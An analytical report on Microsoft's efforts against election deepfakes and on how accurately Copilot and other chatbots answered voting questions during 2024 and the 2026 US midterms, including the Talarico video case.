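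- The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which maintains the technical standard for content credentials, would run a campaign to explain credentials and watermarks.
- International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, would train election authorities, journalists and civil society groups.
- Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, would update its guidelines for companies that make or distribute synthetic media.

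The announcement doesn't give the other three amounts. The projects are sensible, but $2 million is only a tenth of a cent for each of the two billion people Microsoft expected to vote that year. Some of the money also went to promoting a standard that Microsoft had helped create. Neither company set a target for judging whether the training worked.

### What Microsoft told the Senate

At a Senate forum on AI and elections the day after the November promises, Masterson described what Microsoft saw as its duties. He called it "a baseline responsibility" for companies with image generators to show where their images came from, and said Microsoft already attached credentials to every image from Bing Image Creator. He said industry and government should agree on one standard so that campaigns could sign their own material. He also said candidates should have some recourse against malicious fakes,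 but didn't specify what kind. He acknowledged that AI tools might accidentally give voters wrong information.

In May 2024, Warner wrote to every signatory of the Munich accord that its impact would depend on the "efficacy – and durability" of what they did, Augusta Free Press reported. In her reply, which is undated but seems to be from late May, Hutson could point to several measures. Microsoft had extended credentials to images from Designer, Copilot and its business image tools, and LinkedIn had begun to label images and videos that carried them. Microsoft was giving detection software and data to TrueMedia, a nonprofit that checked suspicious media for journalists and governments. It had also opened a web page where candidates could report deepfakes of themselves, but the page covered only fakes on Microsoft's own services, not those on X, Facebook or TikTok.

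Hutson was less forthcoming when Warner asked for numbers or new commitments. When he asked how many people had engaged with Microsoft's education programs, she described the programs but gave no number. She also didn't answer his question about whether Microsoft's licenses required other companies that built on its AI to add credentials. When he asked whether Microsoft would join a common database of deceptive content, she didn't say yes or no. She described existing databases for child abuse and terrorist material, and noted that these rely on clear shared definitions of what is harmful. Such definitions are difficult to establish for political fakes.

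Warner tried again on March 16, 2026, with a letter to 17 companies, including Microsoft. He asked them to attach credentials and prominent visible watermarks to AI media, adopt license terms that would pass the duty on to resellers, share detection methods, and give journalists a quick way to get suspicious files checked. Several of these requests repeated questions from 2024. He also invited each company to make a public commitment, and Microsoft does not appear to have made one. In June, Bernard (2026) found in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that those three companies had published plans, while Microsoft did not seem to have updated its own since the previous election cycle.

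In September, Microsoft (2026) said it would soon revive "Check. Recheck. Vote.", a public campaign that warned voters about deepfakes in 2024. The new version would teach voters to check answers from AI.

On October 21, 13 days before the election, Warner declared that tech companies had failed to keep their deepfake promises. He had sent another letter, this one to 25 companies (Belmore, 2026). His verdict seems too harsh on Microsoft's promises for 2024. It is fairer as a criticism of how long the promises lasted, because Microsoft had tied both its own promises and the accord to a single year's elections.

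Labels were still a particular weakness for the industry. Labeling media at creation does little good if the tools voters consult don't read the labels. The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) thought the problem would take time to fix.

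### Did deepfakes change results, or only trust?

At the Paris Peace Forum in November 2024, Hutson said that deepfakes had not significantly altered election outcomes that year. She thought the damage was subtler: "people are less confident in what they're seeing online." She called this loss of trust the "liar's dividend", according to GZERO Media's *Rebuilding post-election trust in the age of AI*, an account of a discussion that GZERO held in partnership with Microsoft.

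The term "liar's dividend" originally had a narrower meaning than in Hutson's reported usage, which does not involve a liar. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined it for the advantage a dishonest person gains when the public knows fakes exist, because real evidence can then be dismissed as fake. In August 2024, for instance, Donald Trump claimed that a photo of a real crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was made by AI. Public distrust makes such claims easier, but someone still has to exploit it successfully.

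Her judgment about outcomes is plausible. Even Warner, in his letter of March 2026, agreed that the known fakes of 2024 had largely failed to affect the elections in a meaningful way. MTAC's counts of AI use support her judgment but don't prove it. In a state race with a margin of 10,000 votes, a fake that 500,000 voters see would change the winner if it persuaded just over 1% of them to switch sides, because each switch moves the margin by two votes. An experiment would need roughly 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Hutson cited no such study. Her claim is safer for elections with wide margins or where few voters saw a fake.

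The claim about trust needs different evidence. Surveys would have to show that confidence in online material fell during 2024, and researchers would then have to separate the effect of deepfakes from other causes, including warnings about deepfakes. Microsoft itself issued many such warnings. It promoted a quiz called "Real or Not", meant to show people how hard it is to spot an AI image by eye. Anyone who took the quiz seriously should have become less confident in what they saw online. Microsoft may therefore have caused some of the doubt Hutson described, and some of that doubt may be healthy.

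The evidence is better for the liar's dividend in its original sense. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read about real political scandals and then saw made-up responses from the politicians. Falsely calling a story misinformation won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but mostly failed when it was video. It also did not lower general trust in the media. Politicians can therefore benefit from such false claims without a wider collapse of trust, so the two effects need to be measured separately.

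In Paris, Hutson recommended content credentials as a way to rebuild trust, since they would help a campaign prove that a speech is its own. But the recordings that politicians most want to deny usually come from someone else's phone and have no credentials. If voters learn to suspect footage without credentials, a guilty politician can cite their absence to deny a real recording. Young and colleagues also saw this danger, and asked the industry to work on how it displays credentials so that the public does not dismiss genuine media for lacking them.

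## Ginny Badanes on preparing campaigns and informing voters

Most videos have no content credentials to help voters judge them, and Ginny Badanes has worked mainly on what people can do without that help. In 2024 her team trained campaigns to deal with deepfakes and urged voters to watch for them. By September 2026 she was writing about voters who ask AI products, including Microsoft's own Copilot, about elections.

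Badanes came to Microsoft from Republican politics. According to her biography on the Aspen Ideas website, she advised presidential and Senate campaigns as vice president of political services at CMDI, a firm that managed data and ran a fundraising platform for Republican campaigns. Her early work at Microsoft was similar and involved helping campaigns make better use of technology. CIPE's profile of her, *Finding Unique Avenues to Take Democracy Forward*, says she still remembers feeling shaken by allegations of foreign interference.

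Under Badanes, Democracy Forward also worked on media literacy and local news. Her current team, Tech for Society, adds human rights to that work. In January 2023 she published *In the digital age, democracy depends on information literacy* on Microsoft's policy blog, and most of her public advice since then has followed from the idea in that title. She has testified to Congress at least once, before a House subcommittee in November 2019.

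### Training campaigns in 2024

In the first half of 2024, Microsoft staff went to Taiwan, India, the EU, Britain and France to help parties and candidates prepare for deepfakes. Microsoft's *Combatting AI deepfakes* (2024), which Badanes wrote on July 5, dates the Taiwan visit to February, after the year's main election there on January 13.

Badanes announced in the same post that Microsoft would attend both US national conventions that summer to give candidates from both parties information and technical training, without endorsing anyone. Before the first convention, Microsoft would start "Check. Recheck. Vote.", a campaign to warn voters about deepfakes. She called voters who can recognize warning signs and evaluate what they see "the first line of defense".

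The training was partly about using AI. On its page for political campaigns, Microsoft raised the questions of how to protect against deepfakes and how to innovate with AI, and it offered free courses on both election protection and innovation. These goals are compatible, since a campaign can draft emails with AI without faking anybody's voice. But Microsoft sells AI tools, so the courses were also a way of finding customers.

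Candidates could report deepfakes of themselves on the web page that Hutson described to Senator Warner. Around election day, officials could use the communications hub that Smith and Hutson had promised.

Badanes's post has no attendance figures for the training, whereas Burt gave Congress a count of AccountGuard warnings. Attendance would be a weak measure, because the training was meant to help campaigns spot a fake sooner and answer it better. Microsoft could have tested that by sending a fake to trained and untrained campaigns in a drill and timing their responses.

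### Badanes's case for skepticism

In late 2023 Badanes was alarmed about generative AI. During 2024 she described its effect on elections as minimal so far, which matched what Watts's analysts were finding. She was right to limit the claim to elections already held. In April 2025 she argued for healthy skepticism among voters.

A warning can make voters more skeptical without making their skepticism "healthy". Suppose a voter believes 80% of the true stories she sees and 40% of the false ones. If a warning makes her doubt everything a little more, she may end up believing 60% of the true stories and 20% of the false ones. She now falls for half as many fakes, but she has also stopped believing a quarter of the true stories she used to accept. The gap is still 40 points, so she is no better at telling the two apart. Her added doubt could also help a dishonest politician deny a real recording.

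Skepticism is healthier when people also have a way to check what they see, because checking can restore their belief in the true stories. Microsoft's advice has moved in this direction. In 2024 it asked voters to verify sources but also to look for warning signs in the content itself. Most people are bad at spotting these signs, and it gets harder as the fakes improve. By 2026 Microsoft was telling voters not to rely on appearance alone, but to ask where an image or recording first appeared, whether they could find the original, and whether reliable news organizations or official sources were reporting the same thing.

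### The September 2026 post and the new advice

Badanes's next post on Microsoft's policy blog, *2026 midterm elections: Helping voters navigate election information in the age of AI*, came out on September 15, 2026, seven weeks before the midterms. It admits that AI has trouble with election information, which goes out of date fast and may be "incomplete, contested, or stripped of essential context." The Council on Foreign Relations later quoted this admission.

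This is correct. A state may change its registration deadline between elections and leave the old page online, and a county may have its own rules for dropping off a ballot. If a chatbot finds the wrong page, it can state the wrong date as fluently as it would the right one.

Many voters could encounter this. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cited a Pew survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they searched for information with them. That is roughly one adult in five, though the survey figure covers information of every kind. Lisa Reppell, who leads information literacy on Microsoft's elections team, said the 2026 campaign was also meant for voters who search the internet as they always have and now find an AI summary above the results.

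In Microsoft's *AI literacy for voters*, the company tells voters to treat an AI answer as a starting point and gives them several things to do with it:

- Open the links in the answer and make sure they support it. Look at who published each page, when, and whether it concerns the current election.
- Confirm deadlines, polling places, ballot rules and results with the state or local election office.
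- Check what a candidate thinks against original speeches, policy documents or the candidate's website, and use credible independent reporting for context.
- Use AI to summarize long documents or find questions worth researching. Rely on it less for anything local, disputed or changing fast, and don't let it choose a candidate.
- Report wrong answers through the tool's feedback button.

Most of this is sensible. Opening the links is especially useful, because an AI answer can go beyond its sources. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries.

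But the advice to confirm deadlines and polling places with an election office makes the chatbot nearly redundant, since voters could have started there. Microsoft itself recommends going straight to the source for when, where and how to vote. The people most at risk are those who don't check, and they are probably also the least likely to read a page about checking, so what matters for them is how often Copilot is right.

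### How Copilot has done in tests

In the earliest well-known test, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two European nonprofits that investigate automated systems, questioned Copilot (then called Bing Chat) in 2023 about the Swiss federal election and state elections in Bavaria and Hesse. About a third of its answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates, outdated lists of candidates and invented scandals. The researchers told Microsoft about the problems, took another sample a month later and found little improvement.

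In 2024 NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, tested ten chatbots, including Copilot, on 19 false stories from a Russian disinformation network. It put each story to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the story was true, and as a request from someone openly trying to produce disinformation. The chatbots repeated the false story in 181 of the 570 answers (32%), including 29 with a disclaimer. In the other 389, they debunked the story or declined to answer.

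That rate is a poor guide to what a voter would have seen. A third of the prompts came from the would-be propagandist, and many of the stories were about things like supposed corruption by Ukraine's president. The totals also combine ten products, so we can't work out from them how Copilot did.

Both tests are now out of date, since the companies have replaced the models behind these products. A study that had collected 151,872 answers by October 2026 provides much better evidence on voting questions. Gardner (2026) released its interim results eight days before the election in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers took popular questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them, word for word, to seven AI products. The questions covered the voting rules and every candidate in 63 close races.

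In an October sample of answers from seven AI products, 13.9% of those about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The rate was one in four for Copilot, one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven answered the same number of these questions, the other four would have averaged about 7%, and switching from Copilot to one of them would have cut a voter's risk by more than two thirds on average.

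Many of these errors are harmless. Across all seven products, 5.9% of the voting answers, or a little over two fifths of the faulty ones, could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. If the same proportion applied to Copilot's errors, about one in ten of its voting answers could have caused such a mistake.

When the researchers asked four questions in both English and Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32% of the Spanish voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% in English. Gardner argued that AI systems that can't get simple facts right should not provide them. Having chatbots decline questions about voting is safer than letting them give a wrong deadline, but a refusal helps the voter only if it comes with a link to the right office, preferably in her language.

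Copilot's error rate was one in three in the 2023 study and one in four in the later one, but the studies used different countries, questions and definitions of an error, so they can't show whether it improved. They do show that the problem Badanes described in September had been public for almost three years, and that Microsoft had not solved it.

### Why NPR's results were better

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, from August 2026, reported more favorable results. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put the questions to six chatbots, including Copilot. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analyzed it accurately in the body and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots did this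 about three quarters of the time.

The chatbots also left the false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did. This matters for judging Microsoft's advice, because a voter who distrusts chatbots and goes back to a page of links isn't necessarily safer. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, now prefers to start with AI tools when researching unfamiliar subjects. He also asks the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources and try again, a step missing from Microsoft's list, and usually gets a better answer the second time.

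Microsoft's other AI product, the summaries that Bing puts above its search results, failed to debunk the false stories most of the time, while Google's summaries mostly succeeded. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so the sample is small. Microsoft replied that its AI services draw their answers from search results and that it encourages users to review the sources. The failed questions that NPR shared with the company then stopped producing a summary. So Microsoft can withhold an AI answer, but in this case it did so after reporters had pointed out the failures.

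NPR and Gardner reached different verdicts largely because they tested different things. A chatbot can be good at recognizing Russian propaganda and bad at finding the current registration deadline in Nevada. The false stories NPR tested first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and NewsGuard had fact-checked all of them by the time NPR collected the chatbots' answers in mid-July. NPR's test therefore gives little idea of how a chatbot handles a false story on the day it appears.

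### The Talarico video

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Storm-1516 video appeared on X falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The group had made a false accusation of misconduct against Governor Tim Walz of Minnesota in the previous election. The Talarico video passed 850,000 views within a day, and X suspended the account that posted it.

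The next morning, NewsGuard asked several AI products whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse. Copilot repeated the false claim. So did Google's Gemini and its AI Overview, which cited pages that didn't mention the matter.

The Council on Foreign Relations attributed this to a data void, a subject on which little or no reliable information exists yet. A day-old video can't be in a model's training data, so the chatbot almost certainly found the claim through live web search and wrote its answer from some of the pages that came back. On the first morning, most pages that mentioned an accusation against Talarico would have been repeating the video. Reporters need time to trace a video and call the people in it, and until they publish, there is no rebuttal for the search to find. A model may also treat twenty pages that repeat the same video as twenty separate sources.

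The question made it harder because somebody had accused Talarico once the video was out, so a plain "yes" would have been true but badly misleading. A good answer would have said that the accusation came from an anonymous video and that no reliable news organization had confirmed it. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's analysis and once led the US intelligence office that tracks foreign influence, thinks AI companies should make their chatbots flag thin sourcing in this way, as many search engines already do.

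Some propagandists create such conditions on purpose. Lawfare describes the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin sites that publish tens of thousands of articles a week, mainly to influence search engines and AI models rather than human readers. When NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on the network's false claims in March 2025, the chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time. Brandt thought it unclear whether Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots in October 2026 or just got lucky.

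Microsoft did not respond to NewsGuard's request for comment, and it isn't clear whether or when Copilot's answer changed. Five weeks earlier, Badanes had warned that election information can be incomplete and contested. Copilot's answer about Talarico is a good example of this, and it suggests that Microsoft had explained the weakness to voters before fixing it in the product.

Microsoft's checks would have worked unevenly here, and much better for an ordinary mistake about voting:

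| Microsoft's advice | A wrong registration deadline | The Talarico claim on its first morning |
|---|---|---|
| Open the cited pages | Helps if the voter notices that a page is old | Exposes the AI Overview answer, whose sources didn't mention the claim |
| Ask the responsible office or find the original | Settles the matter | Leads to Talarico's campaign, which has an interest in denying it |
| Look for credible reporting | Rarely necessary | Finds little, which is a reason for doubt but no proof |
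| Report the error | Works once the voter knows the right date | Works only if she already knows the claim is false |

Microsoft also tells voters not to share political content they can't verify. This is probably the most useful advice for the first morning, because the voter can follow it without working out whether the claim is true. Following it would slow the claim's spread, but she could still half believe the claim when she votes.

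### Why the Texas result can't settle it

Nobody can tell from the Texas result what effect the video had, whoever won. About eight million Texans voted in each of the 2018 and 2022 midterms. Suppose that half of the 850,000 views came from different Texans who had yet to vote, which is generous, and that the video moved 1% of them from Talarico to his opponent. The margin would change by 8,500 votes, or about a tenth of a percentage point. Polls often miss by several points, so nobody could detect such a change by comparing the result with the polls.

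According to PolitiFact, a group called Citizens for Sanity also posted six ads with AI-generated content mocking Talarico, including one in which a lifelike Talarico preaches in the middle of a street. A voter who turned against him in October might have seen these ads, the Russian video, both or neither.

Copilot's share of any effect is even harder to find in the vote total, because NewsGuard tested Copilot's answers but didn't measure how many voters asked about the accusation. Microsoft could count the people who asked Copilot about it that week and check what it told them, which would be much better evidence of the harm than the election result.
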